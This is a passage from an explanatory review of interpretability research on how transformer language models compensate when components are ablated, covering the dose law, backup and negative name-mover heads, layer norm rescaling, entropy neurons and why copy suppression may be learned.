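The later component's contribution, E, is how much the margin falls between steps 1 and 3. The core has the same dose in both runs, so the damage from changing the core cancels out. E also includes the component's influence on everything after it, so the method can detect components that have little direct effect on the logits.

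### The dose law

Ahmad and colleagues propose that each later component follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how the component's contribution changes with the core's signal. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the signal weakens, and one with positive γ is a relay, whose contribution falls as the signal weakens. The constant, own, is the component's contribution at dose 0, where the core has the same activation on both statements. Any contribution that remains there must come from information that reaches the component by other routes.

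Suppose own is 0.4 and γ is −1. In the intact model, the dose is 1 and the component contributes 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so it opposes the right answer. At dose 0 it contributes 0.4. The same rule produces both values, but an experimenter who compared only these two states would record a rise of 1.0 and might conclude that a backup had switched on.

The table compares this component with two others that show the same rise.

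| | Dose 1 (intact) | Dose 0.5 | Dose 0 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes in the intact model (own 0.4, γ −1) | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.4 | 1.0 |
| Fills in gradually (own 1, γ −1) | 0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| Switches on below dose 0.25 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | 1.0 |

The component that fills in gradually also follows the dose law, even though it contributes nothing in the intact model. It behaves exactly like the backup in Gong and colleagues' formula. With the name movers at strength q, that backup contributes (1 − q)w, a straight line with own equal to w and a slope of −w. A negative slope therefore shows that the component's response to the signal was already in place before the ablation, but not that the component was already opposing the answer.

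Many compensating components already oppose the core's verdict in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues sometimes make the stronger claim that compensating components do this in general, but their fits include exceptions. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral has an own value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 at dose 0, so a researcher who found it by ablation could reasonably call it a backup.

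### Results in four models

Ahmad and colleagues chose the later components from the weights alone, before changing any doses. They looked for neurons and singular directions that strongly promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity, such as "wrong", "fake" or "genuine". The core could reach 81 of the directions they selected. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly failed the statistical test.

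We can learn little about models in general from the ratio of counterweights to relays, because it depends on how the researchers chose the directions. It also varies between models. All 18 directions that passed in Llama were counterweights, while Mistral had 11 counterweights and 8 relays.

One of the strongest counterweights is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma that promotes "wrong". On true statements, its contribution rose from −1.42 in the intact model to +0.47 when the core was at dose −1. In a smaller sample of 50 pairs, the neuron restored 17% of the margin that changing the core had removed on true statements, and 25% on false ones. Llama's strongest counterweight was much weaker, supplying about 1.7% of the margin that remained on true statements.

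To test whether the responses were linear, the researchers fitted each line at doses 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance (R²) at these new doses, depending on the model, but only with separate constants for true and false statements. With one constant for both, the predictions for Mistral were worse than using each direction's average.

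The test shows that the responses are smooth, but it isn't strong evidence that they are linear, because the new doses lie between the ones used for fitting. Linear interpolation between neighbouring measurements predicted the new values with about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error, and a curve through the three fitted points had even less error. But the curvature was small, and allowing for it changed the slopes by less than their standard errors.

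The predictions are also for averages over hundreds of statements. A neuron that switched on at a different dose for each statement could still have a smooth average response. The results are therefore good evidence against neurons switching on at the same dose for every statement, but weaker evidence about what happens on a single statement.

Most responses level off outside the range from −1 to 1, and only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their lines past −1. The law therefore applies only when the core's activation lies between the values it naturally takes on the two statements. Many ordinary ablations put the activation outside this range.

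The slope between two components isn't fixed either. In Mistral, changing both core neurons together at low doses produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to changing each one alone. Ahmad and colleagues also disturbed the models by adding a learned perturbation to many layers at once. Of the 31 directions they compared, 15 came to support the right answer on both true and false statements under the gradual change, under the learned perturbation, and under the two combined. This suggests that the response isn't specific to one kind of damage, but the other 16 directions didn't respond consistently.

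### Can the weights predict the response?

If a later component responds to the core because of how the two are connected, the connection should be visible in the model's weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction the core writes matches the directions each later component reads, and compared this match with that of 2,000 random components in the same layer. Components with a closer match had steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 in Llama, 0.73 in Mistral, and 0.82 in both Qwen and Gemma.

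This supports standing compensation, since the weights don't change during an ablation. But the measure predicts only which components respond most strongly, not whether they are counterweights or relays. It also predicts a component's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope. This is partly expected, since the intact effect is own + γ, but it means the weights may be predicting general importance to the task rather than the slope in particular.

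### Which heads follow the law in GPT-2 Small?

For the name task, Ahmad and colleagues used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and paired each sentence with a copy with the two names swapped. Ten of the heads they studied are in layers 10 and 11, where they can respond to the change. Seven of these followed the law, all of them counterweights.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) separately tested several of the same heads. They measured how much each head helps the right answer by replacing its output with its output on a sentence about three unrelated people, once with the name movers working and once after ablating all three. The table shows the change in each head's effect beside its slope from the dose experiment.

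| Head | Slope γ | Follows the law? | Change in effect when name movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | −0.886 | Yes | +1.52 (from −1.25 to +0.27) |
| 11.2 | −0.127 | Yes | +0.60 (from −0.36 to +0.24) |
| 10.2 | −0.084 | Yes | +0.26 (from +0.05 to +0.31) |
| 11.6 | −0.058 | Yes | – |
| 10.0 | −0.055 | Yes | – |
| 11.9 | −0.018 | Yes | +0.07 |
| 10.10 | −0.018 | Yes | At most 0.02 in size |
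| 11.10 | −0.035 | No, curved | – |
| 10.6 | −0.012 | No, nearly flat | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | −0.004 | No, nearly flat | At most 0.02 in size |

Head 10.7 has by far the largest response in both studies, followed by 11.2 and 10.2. The other negative name mover, 11.10, follows the law only when the experimenters move 10.7 together with the name movers.

Head 10.0 is also a name mover, but it is one layer later than 9.6 and 9.9 and contributes more when they contribute less, so it acts partly as their backup. Ahmad and colleagues list 11.6 as a backup head as well, although it isn't one of the eight in the original circuit.

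Heads 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 are among the backups that behave most like name movers, yet they hardly respond in the dose experiment. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found almost no change in 10.1 and 10.10. The evidence for 10.6 is less clear, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a modest increase and Gong and colleagues found that its direct effect tripled. The experiments differ because Ahmad and colleagues changed only two of the three name movers and replaced their output with a signal for the other name.

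The count of seven also depends on the method. With the replacement activations that Ahmad and colleagues used in the larger models, all ten heads passed the test, though the fitted lines predicted new doses less well. When the researchers left the intact model out of the fit, two of the heads that could respond stopped passing, and one that comes before the name movers, and so can't respond to them, started to pass. The slope of 10.7 is much more reliable than the small slopes near the bottom of the table.

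The table includes more than one kind of compensation. Head 10.7 strongly opposes the right answer in the intact model, so most of its change comes from losing that opposition. Head 10.2 has almost no effect in the intact model but helps once the name movers are gone, so it looks more like a backup. But its response in the dose experiment was nearly linear, which suggests that it fills in gradually, as the backups did when Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down.

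Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that is unaffected by small changes and activates only after a large loss. To find one, a researcher would have to weaken the upstream signal on individual sentences and look for a component whose activity stays flat at first.

### Interactions between heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain compensation by comparing two measures of a head's importance. One is how much the logit difference falls when they remove the head's normal output from an otherwise intact run. The other is how much the logit difference rises when they restore that output in a run on the sentence about unrelated people. If the heads' effects were additive, the two measures would agree.

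Restoring name mover 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.58, but removing it from the intact run lowers the difference by only 0.29. The gap of −2.28 is an interaction, meaning that the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Its signal for the right name matters a lot when 9.9 works alone but less in the intact model, where other components respond to its removal or supply some of the same information.

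The researchers also replaced 9.9's output a little at a time, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the size of the change, as we would expect if the rest of the model responds gradually. We can't tell from this which components respond, because the interaction combines all their responses.

Interactions can also make damage worse. Ablating all the heads outside the name-task circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated. In the damaged model, then, those heads had been pushing towards the wrong name. If models had a general mechanism for repairing damage, we might expect the remaining heads to help when the circuit is ablated.

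### Opposition between neighbouring layers

Patrawala and colleagues' study of neighbouring layers provides evidence, without relying on ablation, that later layers oppose earlier ones even when nothing has been damaged. In the models that showed this opposition, the outputs of consecutive layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before. Layers further apart showed no such pattern.

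One experiment tested whether a layer was responding to the one before it by adding a multiple of the earlier layer's output to the later layer's input. The multiples ran from −1, which removes the output, to 1, which doubles it. The more of this output there was, the more the later layer opposed it, and the relationship was close to linear.

They then calculated how the next layer would respond to very small changes in its input. For the fifty directions that contributed most to the previous layer's output, the responses fell into two groups: the next layer either cancelled almost exactly what had been added or added about half as much again. In pairs of layers that didn't show the opposing pattern, most responses were near zero.

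This is strong evidence that the opposition is present all along, because a mechanism that activates only after serious damage wouldn't respond to a tiny change in a normal run. But the calculation covered just 50 cases with the opposing pattern and 50 without, and in each case the directions examined accounted for only a little over 15% of the variance in the previous layer's output.

When Patrawala and colleagues completely removed a layer's output, the next layer often wrote something similar to what was missing, especially early in the network. If the next layer had only stopped opposing the missing output, it would have written nothing in its place, so it must also be able to produce some of the missing information itself. The researchers caution that removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and that this effect may have a separate cause.

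They suggest that each layer writes several possible features and the next layer removes the ones that don't fit the context. For example, at "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They didn't test this idea. The pattern is also absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the compensation on the name task.

### Iterative inference

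Rushing and Nanda offer a different account, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under it, each layer's input is a rough guess at the next token, and the layer tends to reduce the remaining error. Several components can reduce the same error, and a later one does less if an earlier one has already reduced it.

On the name task, an earlier component would write a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to respond would copy the name and probably also write a second signal that the name has been copied. If an experimenter ablates that head, the first signal remains in the residual stream without the second, so a later head copies the name instead. The later head doesn't need to detect the ablation, because it would also copy the name in an intact model if no earlier head had done so.

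If the hypothesis is right, some heads should do less when their work is already present in the stream. To test this, Rushing and Nanda recorded a head's output, ran the model again and added that output to the stream just before the same head. A head doesn't normally receive its own output, so the added copy imitates the output of an earlier head that has already done the same job.

In GPT-2 Medium, head 21.1 had a smaller direct effect when its own output was added to its input. The effect fell further as the added amount rose from one to three to five times the head's normal output. Heads like this are called self-repressing. Other heads were self-reinforcing, with a direct effect that grew when they received their own output, and some showed a mixture of both.

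Self-repressing heads support the hypothesis, but they don't show that a head detects a signal that its work is done. Head 21.1 could be responding to its favoured token's already high logit. Adding a large vector to the stream also makes layer norm shrink everything else the head reads, which could weaken its response. Self-reinforcing heads are harder for the hypothesis to explain, since they do more when their work is already done.

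Rushing and Nanda also describe evidence against iterative inference as a general explanation. In their experience, other components don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token. Models may use these heads so consistently that training doesn't produce substitutes. S-inhibition heads also count against the hypothesis, because they depend on a chain of earlier heads that would be difficult to repeat in every layer. The hypothesis therefore fits simple tasks that many heads can do, such as copying a name, better than tasks that need several steps.

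Iterative inference is compatible with the dose law, since a head that does whatever work remains could respond linearly. The two accounts differ mainly in what they predict for the model before any ablation. A head that finishes incomplete work should contribute little when earlier heads have already done it, as head 10.2 does, while a head that suppresses an earlier prediction should make the answer worse, as head 10.7 does. GPT-2 Small seems to use both mechanisms on the name task, and neither requires a component that detects another's failure.

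## How much compensation comes from layer norm?

Layer norm causes some of the compensation that follows an ablation, even if no other component changes its output. It divides the final residual stream by a number that depends on the stream's size, so removing one head's output also changes how much every other output contributes to the logits. Rushing and Nanda calculated the size of this effect.

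### Dividing by a smaller number

Researchers can absorb most of layer norm into the neighbouring weight matrices. What remains is the division by a scaling factor S, the standard deviation of the stream's entries. If x is the final stream and u is the right token's unembedding direction, the token's logit is, apart from a constant,

logit = (x · u) / S

Suppose an experimenter ablates a head that has nothing after it that could respond. The head's output changes by Δh and the scaling factor changes from S to S′. The new logit is

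logit′ = (x · u + Δh · u) / S′ = (S/S′) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE = (Δh · u)/S is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original scaling factor. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's result:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose a token has a logit of 12, and we remove a head that contributes 0.5 of it. If S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.23, even though every other component's output is unchanged.

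The first term depends on the whole logit, so it can outweigh a small direct effect. If the head had contributed only 0.1, the same ratio would give 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14, so removing the head would raise the logit by 0.14 even though the head had helped. Rushing and Nanda saw this in Pythia-160M, where zero-ablating a last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive.

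This kind of repair makes the model more confident in whatever the remaining components favour, right or wrong. Rushing and Nanda shift the logits so that their average is zero, and a smaller S then multiplies them all by the same factor. The ranking of tokens stays the same, and the gap between any two grows by that factor, so a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a gap of 10 logits. On the name task, where the gap between the two names averages 3.56, it would add only about 0.07.

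### Why deletion usually shrinks the stream

S is proportional to the length of the stream, once we subtract the mean of its entries. If h is the head's output and r is the rest of the stream, the head adds

‖r + h‖² − ‖r‖² = 2 r · h + ‖h‖²

to the squared length, and deleting the head takes this amount away. The second term is always positive, but it is usually small. Suppose r has length 100 and h has length 5. If the two are at right angles, deleting h shortens the stream by about 0.1%. If their cosine similarity is 0.4, deleting it shortens the stream by about 2%, which is enough for the ratio of 1.02 in the example.

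Rushing and Nanda expect this alignment to be common, because components that contribute to the same prediction often write in similar directions. It should be strongest where a head has a large direct effect, since other components probably also increase the same token's logit there.

They tested this with head 11.2 in the last layer of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. In Pythia models, the heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so no other head or MLP receives this head's output, and any self-repair must come from layer norm. They ablated the head on a million tokens and kept the 2% on which it had the largest direct effect. S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

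The formula helps to explain this order. Zero ablation removes h without replacing it. Resample ablation replaces h with another output, which may be just as long but is unlikely to align with the stream. The stream therefore shrinks mainly because it loses that alignment. If the new output is longer or better aligned than h, the stream grows.

These percentages measure only how often the stream shrank. Zero-ablating another last-layer head, 11.0, shortened the stream by around 5%, which would add about 0.6 to a logit of 12. But zero ablation isn't always so disruptive, and for some heads the three methods change the scale by similar amounts.

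### What the 30% estimate measures

To estimate layer norm's contribution more generally, Rushing and Nanda split self-repair into changes in later heads' direct effects, changes in later MLPs' direct effects, and a remainder. They measured all direct effects with the original scaling factor, so the remainder is the part due to rescaling. It averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect across many layers of several models.

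The paper sometimes describes this as 30% of self-repair, but the calculation divides by the direct effect. For example, a head might have a direct effect of 1, and later changes might restore 0.6, including 0.3 from layer norm. Layer norm would then account for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

The average also depends heavily on two choices. Rushing and Nanda again kept only the top 2% of tokens for each head, and they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Without these steps, tokens with a direct effect near zero produced huge percentages that dominated the average.

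Capping also distorts the average. If rescaling restored 60% of the direct effect on half the tokens and made the loss 60% worse on the other half, the true average would be zero, but the capped average would be 30%. Rushing and Nanda point out that rescaling might instead exceed the head's whole direct effect on about 30% of tokens. They treat the capped average as a sign that the effect exists and is substantial, but caution against reading it as a precise measurement. Individual heads also vary widely around the average.

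### Why swapping a signal gives a much smaller figure

When Ahmad and colleagues weakened the core neurons' signal, a counterweight's contribution rose. They report that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

If only the final scaling factor changed, every component's contribution would be multiplied by the same ratio, g = S/S′. A component that contributed E₀ in the intact model would then change by

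(g − 1) × E₀

They measured g on 50 pairs of statements in each of three models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and compared this prediction with the observed change in one strongly responding neuron per model. The 4.5% comes from a neuron in layer 27 of Qwen. It contributed −2.86 on true statements in the intact model, and g fell to 0.890 at the most extreme dose, so rescaling predicts a rise of about 0.315, compared with an observed rise of 6.94.

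That dose was −7, far outside the range of activations that the statements naturally produce. At dose −1, where the core takes the value it has on the partner statement, rescaling explained at most 0.6%. Rescaling predicted a change in the wrong direction in six of the twelve comparisons in their table. It also can't explain why some neurons switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it, because multiplying a negative number by a positive ratio leaves it negative.

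The 4.5% and the 30% describe different quantities, so they are compatible. Rushing and Nanda measured how much rescaling adds to the correct token's total logit, while Ahmad and colleagues measured how much it changes one component's contribution. In the example with a logit of 12 and a ratio of 1.02, rescaling restores almost half of the lost 0.5. If one of the remaining components is a counterweight that contributes −1, the same rescaling changes its contribution by only −0.02.

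The interventions also affect the stream differently. Suppose the core is the only component that writes along some direction, and it normally writes +3 there. Deleting its output changes this to 0 and shortens the stream. Replacing it with the opposite signal, −3, leaves the length unchanged, and overshooting to −9 makes the stream longer. More generally, if a swap adds a multiple d of the core's direction w to the stream x, the squared length becomes

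‖x + d w‖² = ‖x‖² + 2d (x · w) + d² ‖w‖²

The middle term is negative when the swap opposes what the stream already contains, but the last term is always positive and grows faster with the size of the swap. A small swap therefore tends to shorten the stream, and a large one tends to lengthen it.

This fits most of what Ahmad and colleagues observed. In Gemma and Qwen, where they changed two core neurons together, the stream grew on true statements as the dose became more extreme. In Llama, where they changed only one, it kept shrinking, and g reached 1.157. They don't apply their result to deletion, but they recommend keeping the scaling factor fixed in any experiment that deletes a component.

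Their test has two other limits. The 4.5% is a maximum over three neurons with large responses, so rescaling could explain a larger share for a component whose contribution hardly changed. The test also covers only the final layer norm. A later neuron receives the residual stream through its own layer norm, and a change in scale there could alter its activation.

### Layer norm's share on the name task

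Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated rescaling from the other sources of compensation on the name task. They zero-ablated the heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and measured every component's contribution to the logit difference with the scaling factor from the intact run. Total repair then splits into three parts:

repair = suppression released + change in all other components + rescaling

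When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten strongest copying heads, repair totaled 0.97 logits. Copy-suppression heads contributed 0.32 by suppressing less, and other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51. That leaves about 0.14 logits, or 14%, for layer norm's rescaling. As they removed more heads, rescaling never contributed more than 0.21 logits, and beyond about 140 heads its contribution became slightly negative. The average logit difference was still positive then, so the residual stream's norm had probably grown larger than in the intact model.

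We should expect layer norm to account for a modest share of the compensation on this task, because rescaling multiplies a small gap between the logits of two names. The 30% estimate is for a single token's logit, which can be much larger than that gap.

The balance between the other two parts changes with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after removing enough copying heads to cut the direct effect by 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, released suppression recovered about 73% of the loss, and all three sources together recovered slightly more than was lost. In the 12-billion-parameter model, released suppression recovered only a little over 10%, and 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost.

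The best-known figure for GPT-2 Small comes from McDougall and colleagues, who attribute 39% of self-repair to the two negative heads. They don't say whether they kept the scaling factor fixed for this measurement, though they did fix it in a separate experiment where they edited the queries of later heads.

This omission probably matters little. Rescaling multiplies a head's contribution after the ablation. By Gong and colleagues' measurements, the remaining heads together contribute about 2.1 logits after the ablation, about 2.3 more than before it. A ratio of 1.05 would inflate this rise by about 0.1. The corrected share would be between roughly 36% and 41%, depending on which heads received the extra amount.

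The denominator matters more, since it covers only attention heads and leaves out MLPs and the rescaling of everything else in the stream. For example, in Gupta and colleagues' figures for GPT-2 XL, released suppression is 33% of total repair, but 39% if we leave out rescaling. The match with GPT-2 Small is a coincidence, because the models and the sets of components differ.

Rescaling could also distort a search for backup heads, because removing the name movers changes how strongly every later output affects the logits. Gong and colleagues repeated their search with the scale frozen, and the AUC of their ranking rose from 0.941 to 0.983. It should have fallen if rescaling had made ordinary heads look like backups, so the growing importance of the backups doesn't come from rescaling.

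### Removing a head that opposes the answer

When the ablated head is negative, rescaling can exaggerate or hide its importance. The table applies the formula to a token with a logit of 12.

| Removed head's direct effect | S/S′ | Change with scale fixed | Actual change | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.02 | −0.5 | −0.27 | +0.23 |
| −0.5 | 1.02 | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.98 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

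If removing the negative head shortens the residual stream, the logit rises by more than the head was suppressing it, so the head looks more important than its direct effect suggests. The logit rises by less if removing the head lengthens the stream, and only this case resembles ordinary self-repair.

The sign of 2 r · h + ‖h‖² determines which case applies. Deleting a head lengthens the stream only if this sum is negative, so the head must oppose the rest of the stream strongly enough to outweigh its own squared length. A copy-suppression head writes against a direction that earlier components wrote in, which makes part of r · h negative. But it also writes along many other directions, and these could make the sum positive. So even if we know that a head suppresses a word, we can't infer whether deleting it would lengthen or shorten the stream.

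Rushing and Nanda's measurements don't establish how much compensation comes from layer norm for head 11.10. They plotted scaling ratios for a last-layer head of GPT-2 Small, but the caption identifies it as 11.10 and the text as 11.11. They report similar ratios for zero, mean and resample ablation. Even if the head is 11.10, the measurements leave out the cases where a negative head most strongly suppresses the right answer, because they followed the same procedure as for Pythia-160M and kept only the tokens on which the head most strongly promotes it.

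### Models without layer norm

Freezing the scale makes the model perform a calculation that it never performs normally. It is more direct to study a model that doesn't rescale. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) produced such versions of all four GPT-2 models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They went through the layer norms one at a time, replacing each variable scaling factor with a constant and then briefly training the model so that it could adapt.

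Removing layer norm raised the loss only slightly. On held-out web text, GPT-2 Small had a loss of 3.08 without layer norm, compared with 3.01 for a version that kept it and received the same amount of extra training. For GPT-2 XL, the difference was 0.025.

These models also show how much layer norm distorts ordinary measurements. Baroni and colleagues calculated each head's direct effect on the correct token twice, once with the scaling factor fixed, and once by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recalculating the scale. In the original GPT-2 Small, the two results differed by 49% of the average size of the recalculated effect. Later components could not respond in this test, so the whole difference comes from layer norm. In the version without layer norm, the difference was zero.

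The 49% figure averages the size of the errors and ignores their direction, so it includes cases where rescaling made a head's removal more damaging. It also covers all heads and ordinary tokens, including many tokens on which a head does very little. It therefore doesn't show that layer norm causes half of all self-repair.

If someone removed the name movers from the version of GPT-2 Small without layer norm, any compensation would have to come from changes in later components. Baroni and colleagues used the name task instead to test whether a common gradient-based shortcut for estimating the effects of patching becomes more accurate without layer norm. It didn't, so other nonlinear parts of the model must cause most of the shortcut's errors.

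The modified models aren't perfect substitutes for the originals either. In one original model, 55% of heads put at least 30% of their attention on the first token, compared with 45% in its version without layer norm. The models also became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Part of this change probably comes from neurons that work by changing the scale.

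### Neurons that use the scaling

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied these neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* and called them entropy neurons. They are in the final MLP and write large vectors that barely affect any token's logit directly, because GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions to almost zero. A vector along these directions makes the stream longer, so layer norm divides everything by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. For example, adding a vector of length 20 at right angles to a stream of length 100 increases its length by 2%.

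To test this, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron and measured the change in loss, once with the scaling factor free to change and once with it fixed. Fixing it made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the ablation's effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that ablating the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without layer norm.

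Entropy neurons can respond to earlier attention heads. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens repeated once. Induction heads help the model predict the repeated tokens with high confidence. One entropy neuron, 2378 in layer 11, became much more active during the repeat. When the researchers stopped it from rising above its average activation on the first 100 tokens, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. Forcing induction head 5.1 to attend only to the first token made the neuron much less active, and also doing this to heads 5.5 and 6.9 brought its activation close to the level before the repeat.

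The neuron therefore opposes confident copying, as a copy-suppression head does, but it reduces the model's confidence in every token instead of lowering one word's logit. Removing the induction heads should make the neuron activate less, which should reduce the norm of the residual stream and increase the remaining logits. This compensation would come from weaker opposition to copying, but Rushing and Nanda's method would attribute it to layer norm because the neuron has almost no direct effect. Fixing the layer norm scaling factor would hide the compensation entirely.

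Rushing and Nanda's test on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M avoids this problem, because the final MLP runs in parallel with that head and can't respond to it. In GPT-2, each layer's MLP runs after its heads, so entropy neurons can respond to any head in the model, including head 11.10. Nobody has measured how much of the 30% they account for. An experimenter could measure this by holding these neurons at their original activations while letting the scaling factor change.

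## When and why do models learn suppression?

Suppression probably lowered the training loss in some way other than by repairing damage, at least when negative heads first formed. These heads oppose earlier heads even in an undamaged model, and ordinary training doesn't remove heads. Researchers can narrow down how suppression helped by looking at which models have negative heads and when the heads appear during training.

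### Which models have suppressing heads?

McDougall and colleagues found the strongest negative heads in GPT-2 Small and in Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2. GPT-2 Medium has heads with similar weights that also push against predicting the correct name on the name task. Copy suppression also occurs in Pythia but is weaker there.

Some heads lower a word's logit without seeming to follow the copy-suppression rule. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) reproduced the name-task circuit in GPT-2 Medium and found one active negative head, 19.1. If a text mentions Matthew and Robert and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", the head attends to the second "Robert" and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model because the right answer is "Matthew". Head 19.1 contributed more to the logit difference than any other head.

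Several heads in layers 14 to 18 have already promoted "Matthew" by layer 19, so a head that suppressed the model's current prediction should attend to "Matthew" instead. The heads that most influence head 19.1's query are 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, and unexpectedly, none of them is among the main name-promoting heads. GPT-2 Small's negative name movers, by contrast, use the name movers' output to choose between the two names.

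Head 19.1 does much less on another task, in which Merullo and colleagues gave the model a worked example about the colours of three objects, followed by a similar question. The head contributed only about 1% of the logit difference. It attended mostly to the first token, and a little to the colour words and the worked example's answer. Suppressing that answer might stop the model from repeating it.

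Recent studies have found opposing heads in other settings. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models pairs of digits that a hidden rule labels A or B. One rule assigns A when the digits add up to more than 7. After seeing four labelled pairs, the model had to label a fifth. Some heads supported the right label and others, which Wang calls cancellers, opposed it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of rule.

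These cancellers may not be copy-suppression heads. Most of them come after a head that supports the right label, so they could be responding to it. But they attend less to the example labels than the supporting heads do, and more to the punctuation between items. In the 410-million-parameter model, though, the most strongly opposing head gets almost all of its opposition from what it reads at the labels. The cancellers' role also depends on the task. One group that opposed the right label in that model supported the right answer in an antonym task.

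In Gemma 3, some heads help change the answer when a prompt contains a negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identified five such heads in the 12-billion-parameter model and restored their outputs to what they were without the negation. This moved the model's preference 21.4% back towards the original answer, compared with 2.1% for random sets of five heads. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%. For one head in the larger model, restoring only what it read from the answer tokens raised the original answer's log-probability by 0.129. That head therefore lowers the probability of an answer it reads in the text, but the comparison doesn't show whether it does so because the model is already predicting that answer.

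Other heads may suppress copying selectively. In *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Wiegman and colleagues (2025) re-examined heads that earlier work had linked to recalling facts, and concluded that they penalise copying a false statement from the text but reward copying a true one. A pure copy-suppression head would penalise copying in both cases.

Adding up everything that lowers a token's logit can easily overstate how common suppression is. Across 18 models, Oskin found that the contributions opposing the predicted token typically totalled seven times the net contribution in its favour, as when +80 of support and −70 of opposition leave a net of +10. But the opposition is spread very thinly across components. In his own model, which has GPT-2 Small's architecture, about half of the 46,080 components are needed to account for 90% of the total absolute contribution.

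He also searched for components dedicated to suppressing a particular token, using pairs of positions where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different words. In at least 95% of pairs, the losing word in each context still had net support, and it lost because the other word had more. Removing the losing word's eight strongest suppressors made it win in 8–26% of pairs, but the components opposing it were no different from those opposing any other token.

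This is good evidence against treating all opposing contributions as copy suppression. It doesn't rule out copy-suppression heads, because Oskin didn't select cases where the losing word was one the model had wrongly copied from the text. Head 10.7 also changes the average loss by only about 0.01, so its effect could easily go unnoticed in such large totals.

### What could suppression be for?

Models may learn suppression because of dropout. If a copying head is sometimes disabled during training, later heads that respond by keeping the output stable could be useful. Tied embeddings are another possible reason. A model with tied embeddings uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score the next token, so the vector for the current word also raises that word's own logit. After "love", for example, the model starts out favouring a second "love". McDougall and colleagues suggest that negative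 heads could form to offset this.

Pythia models have neither dropout nor tied embeddings but still show some copy suppression, so neither feature can be necessary. Either could still make suppression stronger, since the strongest cases are in GPT-2 models, which have both. Comparing the two families can't separate the effects of these features, because the families differ in both. Training otherwise identical models with only one of the features would be a better test. To test the tied-embedding theory, researchers could also check whether a negative head attends mostly to the current word early in training, when, under that theory, it would be offsetting that word's own vector.

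The other two theories apply to any language model. One is that negative heads reduce overconfidence, as in the hedging explanation for the negative name movers. The other is that they correct naive copying by earlier heads, which learn to promote words that have already appeared and sometimes promote them too strongly.

To test the overconfidence theory, McDougall and colleagues measured how each head's direct effect changes the entropy of GPT-2 Small's predictions. Most heads lower the entropy, concentrating the probability on fewer words. Head 10.7 raises it and stands out the most, though 11.10 and 8.10 also have a noticeable effect.

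They also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives 100 predictions a probability of 70% each, about 70 should be right, and the model is overconfident if fewer are. Their overconfidence score is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for a model that is always completely certain. Most heads raise the score, but head 10.7 lowers it substantially.

The paper then states that removing head 10.7's direct effect turns GPT-2 Small from overconfident to underconfident. This conflicts with the measurements, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. The statement probably has the direction reversed. If the size of the change is right, 10.7's effect on calibration is larger than the intact model's net overconfidence.

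Even so, reducing overconfidence may be only a side effect. In the earlier "love" and "war" example, suppressing the wrongly copied "love" also lowers the model's highest probability from 0.5 to 0.44 and raises the entropy. A head that formed to correct naive copying could therefore produce the same calibration results as one that formed to reduce overconfidence.

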